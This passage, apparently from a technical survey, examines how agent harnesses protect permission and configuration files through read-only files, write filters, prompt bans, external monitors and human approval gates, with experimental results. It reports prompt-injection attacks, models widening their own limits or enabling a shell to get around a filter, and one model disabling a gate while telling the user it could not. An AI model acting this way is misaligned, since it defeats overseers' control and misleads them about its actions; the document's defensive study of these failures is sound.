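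The comparison also counts only the decisions the agent needed in order to continue, so it excludes the user's final review of staged changes. The test program always approved requests and, where possible, told the agent not to ask again. A person might refuse some requests or approve them only once, which would produce more interruptions. The researchers also instructed the agents to use shell commands, so the results don't show how well YoloFS works with a normal mix of shell commands and built-in file tools.

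### Files the agent has to write itself

Read-only protection works best for files that an agent has no reason to change. Chen and colleagues examined a harder case, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that stores its instructions, configuration and memory in ordinary files and has to update some of them as it works. An attacker who takes control of the agent through prompt injection can use the agent's write permission to corrupt the files it updates.

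The researchers recorded the agent's file activity during coding, research, operations and general tasks. They simulated six levels of read-only protection, each covering more files than the last, and calculated how many of 23 kinds of attack each level would block. The last four columns show the percentage of legitimate writes to these files that each level would still allow.

| Read-only files | Attacks blocked | Coding | Research | Operations | General |
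|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Persona and user profile | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| All instruction files | 39% | 100% | 100% | 61% | 92% |
| Instructions and configuration | 61% | 100% | 100% | 11% | 69% |
| The above and the main memory file | 70% | 93% | 90% | 9% | 31% |
| All these files and the daily logs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues recommend making the instructions and configuration read-only. For coding and research, this blocked 61% of the attack types and no legitimate writes, although the recordings contained only 29 legitimate writes for coding and 42 for research. For operations work, it blocked 89% of legitimate writes, mainly because that work often involved changing the configuration.

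The memory files remain writable at this level, and the kernel can't check whether a new memory is true. It receives the same request to add 63 bytes to `MEMORY.md` whether those bytes record a useful fact or an attacker's instruction. Chen and colleagues express this as *A(R)* ⊆ *L(R)*, meaning that every operation an attacker needs on file *R* is one the agent may also perform legitimately. Blocking all the attacks would therefore also block legitimate updates.

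A detector that learned the normal size and timing of writes for each type of work was meant to catch the remaining attacks. Four of the 23 attack types, all small changes to memory files, still escaped detection more than half the time in at least one type of work.

Chen and colleagues consider the other 19 types closed by their combination of read-only files, detection and backups, which is generous given the detector's results. For only two of the nine attack types aimed at memory did the detector catch at least 80% of attacks in every type of work. It also raised false alarms on 8% of legitimate writes in operations work and 36% in coding, where it had fewer examples to learn from. A simpler detector that reported every file change caught all the attacks but also flagged 84% of legitimate writes on average.

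Backups restored the files in all 640 simulated cases where the researchers assumed that someone had detected the attack. They failed in another 80 cases where the attack also deleted the backups, so the backups need a separate account. Restoring an old copy also loses legitimate changes made since. In operations work, the average loss rose from 4 writes when backups ran every 5 writes to 35 when they ran every 60.

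Storing the agent's permission rules and its working memory in separate files would avoid much of this conflict. The operating system could then keep the rules read-only while the agent continued to update its notes. This doesn't work when the rules share a file with settings that the agent needs to change, as they do in Dispach.

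## Write filters for policy, permission and configuration files

When permission rules share a file with everyday settings, making the whole file read-only blocks useful changes along with harmful ones. A write filter can be more selective because it checks each attempted write and allows or blocks it based on what it would change.

Write filters differ in how much of a change they check. A path filter checks only which file the agent is trying to change. A field filter also checks which fields would change, so it can let an agent edit its schedules but not its deny list. A value filter also checks the new setting, so it could let an agent remove someone from the list of people who may message it but not add anyone. Finer filters need more information. A path filter needs only a list of file names, while a field filter has to parse the file and needs a description of what each field does.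 A value filter also needs rules for which settings are stricter than others.

### Filtering by path

Codex applies a path filter in its default mode for local work. Its sandbox lets commands write to the project folder but keeps certain folders inside it, and everything in them, read-only. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (undated) names `.git` (the repository's history and hooks), `.codex` (Codex settings) and `.agents` (other agent files). In some projects, `.git` is a small file that points to a folder elsewhere, and Codex then protects that folder too; otherwise the hooks would be writable.

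The operating system enforces these limits except in full-access mode, which removes the sandbox. OpenAI promises to protect `.codex` and `.agents` only when they already exist as folders, so a project without them may have the same weakness as a Zed project without a `.git` folder.

A user can also lose the protection by writing a custom permission profile, a named set of file and network rules that Codex offers as a beta feature. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises users to extend the built-in workspace profile instead of starting from scratch, because the built-in one keeps `.codex` read-only unless the user overrides that rule. Profiles govern only commands in the local sandbox. Tool servers, app connectors and commands that a user has approved to run outside the sandbox have separate controls.

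Claude Code has a longer list of protected paths, and in most modes it asks for a decision where Codex would refuse. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* has no date, but it covers releases up to version 2.1.261. The result of a write to a protected path depends on the permission mode:

| Permission mode | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) and `acceptEdits` | Asks the user |
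| `plan` | Sends the write to a classifier if one is available, and otherwise asks the user |
| `auto` | Sends the write to the classifier |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Allows the write |

In Claude Code, the classifier is a second model that reviews actions in the user's place. Write protection is off in `bypassPermissions` mode, and also in a planning session if the user started Claude Code with that mode available. In such a session, the agent is still instructed to plan without editing, but Claude Code carries out any edit it attempts. An explicit deny rule blocks the write in every mode.

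Claude Code checks for protected paths before it considers the allow rules in a settings file, so an allow rule for `.claude` doesn't remove the protection, even if an agent manages to add one. But when the agent asks to write to `.claude`, the approval prompt lets the user approve all its later writes there for the rest of the session. A user who chooses this option for a harmless edit also approves later edits to the permission rules.

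A path filter protects only the files and folders on its list. Anthropic's list includes `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder but not a `CLAUDE.md` file in the project's main folder. In `acceptEdits` mode, the agent can therefore edit that file, which holds its standing instructions, without asking for approval.

One way to keep the list complete is to build it from the files the program loads. pi-governance, a policy add-on for agents, does this for its own configuration. Its *Security Hardening* guide explains that a built-in guard protects the configuration file read at start-up, wherever it is, and the rules file it refers to. The guard runs before every other check, no setting can switch it off, and it logs each blocked attempt as `config_tampered`. When the agent uses a file tool, the guard has the exact path, but for shell commands it can only search the text for suspicious patterns.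 The guide therefore recommends a second layer, in which another account owns the files and the agent's account can only read them.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes two requirements for path filters. First, a harness should apply its protected-path refusals before it considers the permission mode, a hook's answer or a person's approval. The paper's own harness did not meet this requirement. Second, a sandbox rule should also cover creating, renaming and removing the protected path and its parent folders, because a rule about a path no longer covers a file once it has moved. The proposed test, which is simple but tedious, is to try writing to every protected path with every tool in every mode.

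### Filtering by field: the containment floor

Dispach keeps its settings in a single file, so a path filter can't separate them. Hossain and Mahmud instead built a field filter, which they call a containment floor. Dispach agents change their settings through a tool called `config_set`, which takes a field name and a new value. The tool checks that the resulting file is valid and saves it without asking the user. The floor is a set of refusals inside that tool that protect six scope and gate fields and leave capability fields, such as schedules, open to the agent.

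| Field | What it controls | Class | What the floor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `writeRoots` | Folders the file tools may write to | Scope | Any value |
| `allowFrom` | People who may message the agent | Scope | Any value |
| `server.host` | Network address on which the agent's interface listens | Scope | Any value |
| `server.tokenEnv` | Variable that holds the access token for that interface | Scope | Any value |
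| `tools.policy.deny` | Commands the agent may not run | Gate | Any value |
| `tools.untrusted.onMutate` | Whether the agent may write after reading untrusted content | Gate | Only `allow` |

The tool rejects any new value for five of the fields because it can't always determine whether that value is narrower than the old one. Suppose an agent replaces the writable folder `/home/ana/notes` with `/home/ana/work`. Neither folder contains the other, and the tool has no way to determine which one matters more. "Narrower" also has no clear meaning for the name of a variable that holds a token. Rejecting every value avoids these judgments but also blocks some safe changes. For example, an owner can't have the agent remove a former colleague from `allowFrom`.

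In simplified form, the tool works like this:

```text
config_set(field, value):
    if field or value contains the key writeRoots or allowFrom:
        refuse
    if field is server.host, server.tokenEnv or tools.policy.deny:
        refuse
    if field is tools.untrusted.onMutate and value is "allow":
        refuse
    if field is not on the list of settable fields:
        refuse
    if the changed file would be invalid:
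        refuse
    save the file
```

The tool searches for `writeRoots` and `allowFrom` at any depth because they can sit inside larger blocks of settings. Otherwise, an agent could change the list of permitted senders by replacing the whole block of message channels that contains it. The tool ignores capitalisation when it compares names.

If a developer adds a field to Dispach, the agent can't set it until someone puts it on the list of settable fields. Forgetting to list a field causes an inconvenience rather than an unnoticed security hole, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Developers still need judgment, because they can add a dangerous field to the list by mistake.

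The earlier request was to make the agent's interface reachable from a laptop on the same wifi. The interface currently listens on `127.0.0.1`, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The model calls `config_set` with `server.host` and an address that other machines can reach. The tool finds neither `writeRoots` nor `allowFrom` in the call, but then it finds `server.host`, so it refuses the call and leaves the file unchanged.

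The floor blocks the change even though the owner wanted it, because `config_set` can't distinguish an owner's request from a stranger's. An owner who wants a wider limit has to edit the file directly. YoloFS (Zhong et al.) avoids this problem by having the kernel identify the agent's processes, but a settings tool that only the agent calls has no equivalent signal.

### Filtering by value or direction

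The floor has a different rule for `onMutate` because one known value, `allow`, turns off the check on writes made after the agent has read untrusted content. The tool can reject that value and still let the agent choose a stricter one, such as `confirm`.

Claude Code filters values when it reads settings. A project's settings files can choose the permission mode in which a terminal session starts, but Anthropic says that they can't select `auto` or `bypassPermissions`. If a project file contains `bypassPermissions`, the session starts in Manual mode. This catches the value even if a shell command or another program wrote it, which a filter inside a single editing tool would miss. Claude Code also ignores `auto` in a project file, but it then uses its built-in default instead of the mode in the user's personal settings. On some plans that default is auto mode, so an agent that wrote `auto`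 into a project file could still override a user's choice of Manual mode. The user's personal settings file can select `bypassPermissions`, so it needs its own protection.

A filter by direction compares the new limit with the old one. It accepts a change only if everything the new limit permits was already permitted:

*permitted*(new) ⊆ *permitted*(old)

The check is easy for a list of people, where every name on the new list must also be on the old one. Each new writable folder must lie inside an old one after the filter has followed any links. In a deny list, by contrast, every old ban must remain. Patterns are much harder to compare, because two that look different can match many of the same commands.

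Landlock, the Linux mechanism described earlier, avoids the comparison because it only adds restrictions. An agent's settings tool could do the same with an operation that can add bans but can't remove them. The containment floor has no such operation for its deny list, so it stops an agent from banning even one more command.

### Testing the floor

Hossain and Mahmud tested the floor in September 2026 with 18 requests:

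- Six indirect requests described an outcome without naming a field. Besides the wifi request, they included one to let a named colleague message the agent and one to stop telling the user that a command was denied.
- Six direct requests named the change to a protected setting.
- Six controls asked for legitimate changes, such as a different model temperature, which the floor should allow.

Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings. In preliminary runs without that permission, the main model changed nothing, because the tool's description included an instruction not to configure things on its own initiative. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often agents widen their limits unprompted.

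The researchers compared six setups. One had no protection. Three had no floor, but the agent's instructions included a ban that named the six fields, the six forbidden effects or both. Two had the floor. In one, the tool descriptions never mentioned it, and in the other, Dispach's normal descriptions named the protected fields. All the setups except that last one used the same tool descriptions, so differences in those descriptions can't explain their results.

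Before calling any model, a test program wrote each protected field to a scratch copy of the settings file without the floor, to confirm that the writes could succeed. Otherwise, a model's failure to change an unwritable field would have looked like good behaviour.

For each case, the researchers then recorded whether the model attempted a protected write and whether the file contained a protected value afterwards. They took the attempts from the arguments the tool received and the results from the file itself, not from the model's reply. In one case, the model switched off the `onMutate` gate and then told the user that it couldn't do so.

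The main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, received each request six times in most setups. The table shows the number of cases, and each pair lists attempted writes first and saved writes second.

| Setup | Indirect requests | Direct requests | Controls completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8 / 8 of 36 | 17 / 17 of 36 | 21 of 36 |
| Ban naming fields | 10 / 10 of 36 | 0 / 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Ban naming effects | 0 / 0 of 36 | 19 / 19 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
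| Both bans | 3 / 3 of 18 | 1 / 1 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Floor, neutral descriptions | 3 / 0 of 36 | 23 / 0 of 36 | 22 of 35 |
| Floor, normal descriptions | 0 / 0 of 35 | 25 / 0 of 36 | 20 of 32 |

With no protection, the model saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases, or 35%. It changed `server.host` in 10 of the 12 cases that targeted that field, including 5 of the 6 attempts at the wifi request. In this setup it never added the colleague to `allowFrom`, but that change was harder to make because the model had to replace the whole list of channels.

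The researchers also tested Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, running each request once. Without protection, it saved a protected value in 7 of 12 cases. Across both models, the two floor setups produced 167 valid cases. The models attempted a protected write in 65 of them, and the tool saved none of those writes.

The code refuses these writes whatever the model does, so none were saved. The 65 attempts are more informative because they show that the models repeatedly tested the floor. A count of saved writes alone can't distinguish a safeguard that stopped every attempt from one that never faced any. Hossain and Mahmud found an example of the second case in another Dispach test, which exposed agents to six hostile pages. In three runs on two models, no harmful write went through, but the models hadn't attempted any, so the gate never ran and the result doesn't show whether it works.

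The floor did not appear to block legitimate changes in the control tasks, but these tasks are a weak test because the model often failed them even without protection. For example, it never completed the scheduling task because it looked for a separate scheduling tool and overlooked the `schedules` field.

The percentages also warrant caution. Hossain and Mahmud developed the floor for their own runtime and wrote the requests themselves. They used only six wordings of each type and ran each wording six times. Because repeated runs of the same wording are not independent tests, they put the effective sample for each type closer to six than to 36.

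In a smaller test in October, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 received each request once. With no protection, Haiku saved a protected value in 5 of 11 valid cases and Sonnet in 8 of 11. Sonnet also added the colleague, which GPT-5.6 Luna had not done without protection. With the floor, the two models together attempted protected writes in 15 of 24 cases and saved none. This suggests that the problem isn't specific to one model, but one run per request is too few for a reliable rate.

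The October test also exposed a fault in Dispach. After the model's first tool call, the harness placed the user's message after the calls made in response to it. In 23 of 36 replies, Sonnet said that the change had been made before the user asked. All the runs described here predate the repair, so the model's attempts after its first call might differ if the test were repeated. The fault can't explain why no writes were saved, because the floor doesn't depend on the order of the conversation.

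### Trying to get around the floor

Hossain and Mahmud also looked for ways to achieve the same effects that the floor would not refuse. They first sent 17 candidate writes through `config_set` without a model. The floor refused five, and the list of settable fields blocked another four. The tool saved the remaining eight, but none widened a limit. For example, an agent could create a message channel with no list of permitted senders, but Dispach treats an empty list as permitting nobody.

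They then gave GPT-5.6 Luna 17 requests designed to find gaps. Some paraphrased the direct requests without naming a field, some hid a protected field inside a larger block, and others pressured the agent after a refusal. Without protection, the model saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases. With the floor, it attempted a protected write in 33 of 98 cases, and none succeeded.

Under pressure, the model usually made a smaller change that the floor allowed. For instance, after the wifi request was refused, it could turn the interface on for the local machine and explain why it had stopped there. This is useful because the owner learns which decision is left to make.

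The search found one serious weakness. Dispach classes the shell as a capability, so an agent may enable it and then use it to edit the settings file directly. When a user asked GPT-5.6 Luna to stop the denials, the model added a rule allowing the shell tool in all five valid runs, though an existing deny rule still took priority. In a separate run of these requests on the smaller model, the agent enabled every tool it knew about, including the shell, in five of 17 cases.

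The floor therefore guarantees only that `config_set` won't save the protected values. Hossain and Mahmud say that anyone relying on the floor must not give the agent a shell. In the version they tested, a newly enabled tool became available at the next start, but in the later public release it can work within the same session. Operators need to either disable the shell in a place the agent can't change or protect the settings file from shell commands with one of the operating-system methods described earlier.

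The list of protected fields was also incomplete. By the end of October, the developers had expanded it from six fields to nine categories. The additions cover the address of a model provider, limits on reading files, the owner's connected accounts and the skills (installable sets of instructions and scripts) that may run code. The experiment would not have counted a change to any of these as self-widening.

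### Banning the change in the prompt

A prohibition in the prompt is easier to add than a filter, since it takes only a few sentences in the agent's instructions. In Hossain and Mahmud's experiment, its success depended on whether the prohibition and the request used similar words.

With the ban that named the six fields, GPT-5.6 Luna saved no protected values in 36 cases of direct requests, compared with 17 without the ban. On indirect requests, it saved 10 with the ban and 8 without it. One indirect request told the agent which variable a secrets manager used for its token. The agent wrote the new name into `server.tokenEnv` in all six runs, even though its instructions named that field and forbade changes to it.

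By contrast, the ban that described effects stopped every indirect request, but the model saved a protected value in 19 of 36 direct cases, slightly more than the 17 without a ban. With both bans, the model still saved a protected value in 4 of 36 cases, compared with 12 of 36 in the same run with no ban.

Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compared the prohibition with the wording of the request instead of the effect of its own action. The pattern fits that explanation, although their study didn't examine how the model reached its decisions. A test of a prompt prohibition therefore needs requests worded differently from the ban. With only the direct requests, the field-naming ban would have looked perfect.

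A ban also does not block a write that the model attempts. In every GPT-5.6 Luna case with a ban, each attempted write was saved. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes one case in which a coding agent changed a file that its instructions listed as protected, but another in which a file owned by the administrator's account stayed unchanged.

### Enforcement outside the model

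*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) compares prompts with external enforcement on a different problem, in which agents can delete files and an attacker can place false instructions in their memory. Hossain and Mahmud cite the first version of the paper to support their own findings, but Leong revised it on 20 October 2026 and warned readers not to cite the first version for its headline results.

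The wording of the planted message also affected whether GPT-5.5 deleted files. The model made no deletions when the message used a dramatic claim of authority, with or without its official-looking heading, but it deleted files in 84% of trials when the message calmly requested routine maintenance. A model's refusal of an alarming message is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse the same action when asked in plainer words. The result doesn't show that false authority persuades the model, because the calm message claimed no special authority.

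Prompt defences worked well on some models. In one test, they cut GPT-4.1-mini's deletion rate from 100% to 1% and brought three other models' rates to zero. But an automated attacker that kept rewriting its message defeated GPT-4.1-mini's strongest single defence within 50 queries. A similar attacker failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries. Leong also found that a model offered under the same name could behave very differently from one month to the next, so a prompt that works now may need retesting after a provider's update.

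The external monitor made two checks. Before a memory record reached the model, the monitor verified a cryptographic tag, which an attacker without the secret key could not produce. When the model requested a deletion, the monitor compared the path with a token that limited deletions to a specific folder. The model could not alter the token because it never saw it.

In 1,350 trials, the monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or untagged records before they reached a model. The other 600 trials each called one of three models. They included 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the monitor stopped all of them. In 34 of those attempts, a link inside the folder led outside it, so checking only the path's text would have allowed the deletion.

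Leong says these trials test whether the code works correctly, not how well it would resist a determined attacker. The trials didn't cover a stolen token, a stolen key or a change to the file between the check and the deletion. Leong released no code or data with the revised version, so the result is hard for others to check.

The monitor could not detect when a permitted action was a bad idea. In another set of 42 trials, the harmful instruction came through a trusted source and the agent held a valid token. The agent deleted files inside the permitted folder in 31 of them.

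A field filter has the same weakness. If an attacker persuades a Dispach agent to enable a tool or change a schedule, the floor allows the write because those are capability fields. If the floor blocked those writes too, the agent's settings tool would lose most of its purpose, so someone who knows why the agent is requesting the change has to decide whether to allow it.

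## Human approval gates: pausing, deciding and resuming

An approval gate holds an action until a person decides whether it may go ahead. That person may have information unavailable to a filter, such as who asked for a change and why. But a good decision is of little use if the action has already run, or if the change written to the file differs from the one the person saw.

### One edit from request to log

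Suppose an agent is preparing a software release. The project's settings hold every `git push` for approval, and the model outputs a tool call that would remove that restriction:

```diff
   "permissions": {
-    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
-    "allow": ["Bash(git status)"]
+    "ask":   [],
+    "allow": ["Bash(git status)", "Bash(git push *)"]
   }
```

The gate must intercept the edit before it runs. This is easy with a file tool but harder when the model writes a program that calls several tools. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, scans such a program before running it and pauses if it finds a call to a tool that needs approval. In the paper's demonstration, CUGA stopped a program that would have deleted a database. The paper's benchmarks measured how many tasks the agent completed,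 so they don't show how often the scan misses a call.

The harness then has to suspend the agent, possibly for days. LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of connected steps, saves the agent's state to permanent storage and returns control to the program that started the agent. When the answer arrives, LangGraph loads the saved state, adds the answer and continues, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) warns that a paused task can't resume if the developer leaves out the component that saves the state.

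Next, the reviewer needs to see the request. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent that sends its user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale. For a settings file, the arguments matter far more than the rationale. A rationale such as "Update project settings for the release" would accurately describe the edit above but hide that the agent could then publish code without asking, so the reviewer should see the changed lines.

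The gate also has to record the decision in a form that software can check. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. Their design stores each approval in a ledger that programs can add to but not rewrite. The record includes a hash of the approved content, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. Adapted to this edit, a record might look like this:

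| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence shown | The changed lines above |
| File before the edit | Hash of the current settings file |
| File after the edit | Hash of the approved version |
| Reviewer | Ana, the project's owner |
| Policy | Version of the rule that required approval |
| Decision | Approved at 14:05, for one use |

Before the change takes effect, a separate program called an adapter compares it with the record and blocks it if they differ. Ana can also correct the proposal, for instance by allowing pushes to only one branch. The record then contains hashes of the original, her correction and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

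The settings file may change while Ana is deciding. *LEANGUARD* (2026) guards against this by tying a confirmation to the exact proposal and the version of the data the proposal was based on. So if a colleague added a deny rule at 14:00, Ana's approval of an edit to the older version would no longer count.

An approval should also work only once. If it remained valid, writing the same settings again could undo a restriction the owner had added in the meantime. *LEANGUARD* reserves the approval before the tool runs, so a crash can't lead to a second attempt while the result of the first is unknown. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions, uses up the approval even if the tool fails, so another attempt needs a new decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead let the adapter retry under the same approval, with an identifier that allows the receiving system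 to recognise a repeat.

If nobody answers, a gate should fail closed. The security layer in *ClawGuard* (2026) queues calls that its rules can't settle. If the user refuses a call or the time limit expires, ClawGuard blocks it and logs the outcome.

An approval gate protects a file only if the agent can't reach the file another way. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require that only the adapter hold the credential for the protected action. For a settings file, write permission serves as the credential, so the gate needs the separate account or read-only protection described earlier. They reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases in code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that software can produce such records, but it doesn't test whether an agent could bypass the gate in live use.

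A gate also covers only one action at a time. An agent might add a script to the project and later ask to run it, and each request could look reasonable alone. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that approval is only one step a wider policy can use. The policy has to specify when to ask, which earlier actions to show the reviewer and what an approval permits afterwards. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

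### Once, for the session or always

An approval can cover one action, all matching actions in the current session, or all matching actions from then on. Broader approvals mean fewer prompts, but the person approves actions they haven't seen.

| Grant | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Once | The action shown | After that action |
| Session | Matching actions in the current session | When the session closes |
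| Always | Matching actions in current and later sessions | When someone removes the saved rule |

In Claude Code, how long an approval can last depends on the action. Anthropic says a user can save approval for a shell command permanently, while approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Some prompts offer only one-time approval.

An "always" grant changes a permission file, because Claude Code saves it as an allow rule in its local settings file. When Ana chooses it, she therefore approves both the command and a rule for future sessions, although the prompt was about the command. Anthropic says Claude Code applies the allow rules in this file without its usual trust step. A well-designed gate would therefore show the exact rule to be saved and where it would apply, as it would for an edit the agent proposed.

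A session grant can have permanent effects too. If it covers Claude Code's `.claude` folder, any rule the agent writes to a file there remains after the grant expires.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found that most of the 15 systems it examined ask the user to approve individual commands or tool calls. Others group related actions or ask the user to approve a whole plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. A plan with the step "configure the release tools" could cover the edit to the `git push` rule without the user seeing that edit. Changes to permission files therefore need their own approval gate, even under an approved plan.

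Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a narrower way to avoid repeated questions. Their gate can reuse an earlier decision only if the policy version is the same, the new case matches the old one apart from minor differences in format, and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. It then writes a new record that points to the original decision. In their code-review example, a reused decision covers only the same change in the same repository, while an allow rule for `git push` covers pushes whose content nobody has reviewed. Such matches may be rare, in which case the method saves little work.

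### Separating the agent from the approver

Accountants have long used separation of duties, under which no one person can both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies this to agents and assumes that the agent itself may be the attacker. The design has four roles:

- The planner drafts actions.
- The policy gate allows each action, refuses it or asks a person.
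- The executor, which has the necessary privileges, checks the approval again and carries out the action.
- The auditor reviews the ledger on a schedule.

The agent cannot write to the gate, its policy or the ledger. In the settings example, the planner would prepare a new version of the file and the gate would record a hash of its bytes. If Ana didn't respond within a fixed time, the gate would treat her silence as a rejection. If she approved, the executor would recompute the hash immediately before using the file and then mark the approval as used.

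Jing added the last two checks because earlier versions failed without them. One version checked only the description of the intended action, so an attacker could replace the prepared file after approval. In a live test, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and limiting each approval to one use raised this to 100%. In a separate set of 31 attacks on approved actions, adding the executor's check of the file's bytes raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

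The main benchmark tested whether disguised dangerous commands could get through, for example by writing a protected path in an unusual form. The table shows the results for 117 attacks and 54 legitimate tasks:

| Setup | Attacks allowed | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules on command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Four roles with file-hash checks | 30.8% | 0% |
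| The same with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. Checking the approved bytes made no difference to these attacks, because they disguise a command before approval instead of changing a file afterwards. All six refusals of legitimate tasks also came from the sandbox. The gate allowed writes in some folders where the sandbox did not, so making the two lists of folders match should prevent many of these refusals.

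No human reviewers took part. For the headline figures, Jing counted every request for approval as approved. The 7.7% therefore does not measure how much a careful reviewer would add, and the 11.1% leaves out the time people would spend answering requests.

The figures for the full sandboxed setup also come partly from a simulation. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five took effect, or 7.6%. This rate was close to the simulated one, but the simulation had predicted none of those five cases. One was a genuine escape, in which a command deleted a file on a different disk volume. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Removing it caused 45 of 88 blocked or harmless payloads to run, and no payload changed in the other direction. All the tests ran on one Windows computer.

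Jing found a less obvious problem in the ledger, which lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. With two processes, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. A lock that let only one process write at a time reduced the loss to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The ledger needs to be reliable for later investigations, and also because a gate that loses the record of a used approval might accept that approval again.

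### Four conditions for a reliable stop

Binding an approval to exact content doesn't ensure that the rest of the agent stops while a person decides. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets four conditions for approval gates, cancellations and time limits:

1. Nothing gated runs between the pause and the decision.
2. A rejected action never runs.
3. After the agent resumes, each action runs at most once.
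4. Once the user has been told that a run is cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

An action counts as having run when it has a visible effect that the tool can't take back by itself. For a settings edit, that would be when the new version replaces the old one. The conditions don't require the gate to reach a decision, so a gate that waited forever would still satisfy them.

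Framework developers don't formally promise these conditions. Khan infers them from the features' names, their documentation and how practitioners describe them. For example, LangGraph's documentation refers to pausing "graph execution", which a developer could easily take to mean the whole graph.

### Tests on six frameworks

Khan tested the conditions with small programs that called no language model. Each program added an entry to a log when an action ran, which made it possible to see whether the action came before or after a decision. The table shows which failures occurred:

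| Framework | Parallel action ran during the pause | Action ran twice after resuming | Action took effect after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrewAI | No gate before actions | Not tested | Yes |

All five frameworks with a gate before the action let a parallel action finish during the pause. The gate suspends only its own branch of work. The other branch finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver a rejection, so even an immediate rejection would come too late to stop it. CrewAI's version at the time asked for feedback only after a tool had run.

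The placement of an approval gate affects which actions it holds. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one gate. All 577 actions running alongside the gate in the same step went ahead during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the gate on the same branch ran, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A developer should therefore put the gate directly before the write to a settings file. If the gate is on a neighbouring branch, a write in the same step will go ahead even though the run appears to be paused.

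The frameworks' behavior may be defensible, because the parallel actions that ran had no gate of their own and a developer may want unrelated work to continue while a person decides. Khan therefore calls the finding a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves open whether each case is a bug or a design choice.

The repeated actions have a different cause. When LangGraph resumes, it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, including anything the step did before it asked for approval. If a step saved a new permission rule and then requested approval for a command, it would save the rule again on resuming. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK avoid this by recording completed work.

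In the Python frameworks, the actions that took effect after a cancellation were running on a background thread, which the cancellation didn't stop. OpenAI's SDK avoids a related problem by refusing to set a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. Another option is to use software designed to resume long-running jobs after a crash. Khan tested one such system, Temporal, and found that it prevented repeated actions but still let a parallel action run while an approval was pending. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that it would prevent this.

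A gate can also lose an action that a person has approved. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this could happen in Google's Agent Development Kit when two approval requests ran in parallel. The test kept the tool calls and decisions the same and traced the fault to how the framework combined the replies. One of two approved changes to a settings file could therefore be missing while the user believes both are in place.

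### How often live models trigger the gap

For a parallel action to slip through, a model first has to request several actions at once. Khan connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had triggered this behaviour in earlier tests. An action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs in which an action ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
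| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model called the consequential tool together with another tool, the consequential action ran. The design made this almost certain, because the test workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. The figure of 215 therefore measures how often these models requested parallel actions on selected tasks, not how often approval gates fail in ordinary use.

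Khan found much less of this behaviour on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark written by other researchers. GPT-4o and Claude usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of tool calls that contained a consequential write also contained an ordinary read. GPT-4o put two or more writes together in 9 of its 52 batches, while Claude never did. The frameworks left the gap open, but the models seldom triggered it.

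This behavior depends on the task. When Khan asked GPT-4o to do two separate things, such as deploying a program and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage this behavior. In another test, a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and four models requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 121 of 400 runs. The refund went through during the approval pause every time.

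Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures. They describe missing support for several simultaneous approvals, repeated work after a resume, and runs that continued after a cancellation. None describes a parallel action that took effect while someone was deciding. There is little evidence of actual harm from this gap, though such actions may happen without users noticing.

### Moving the gate outside the framework

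Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before the tool carries it out. The developer adds a short wrapper to each tool, about 22 lines in Python, and gives each action a name that stays the same if the framework repeats it. SoundGate then checks, in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
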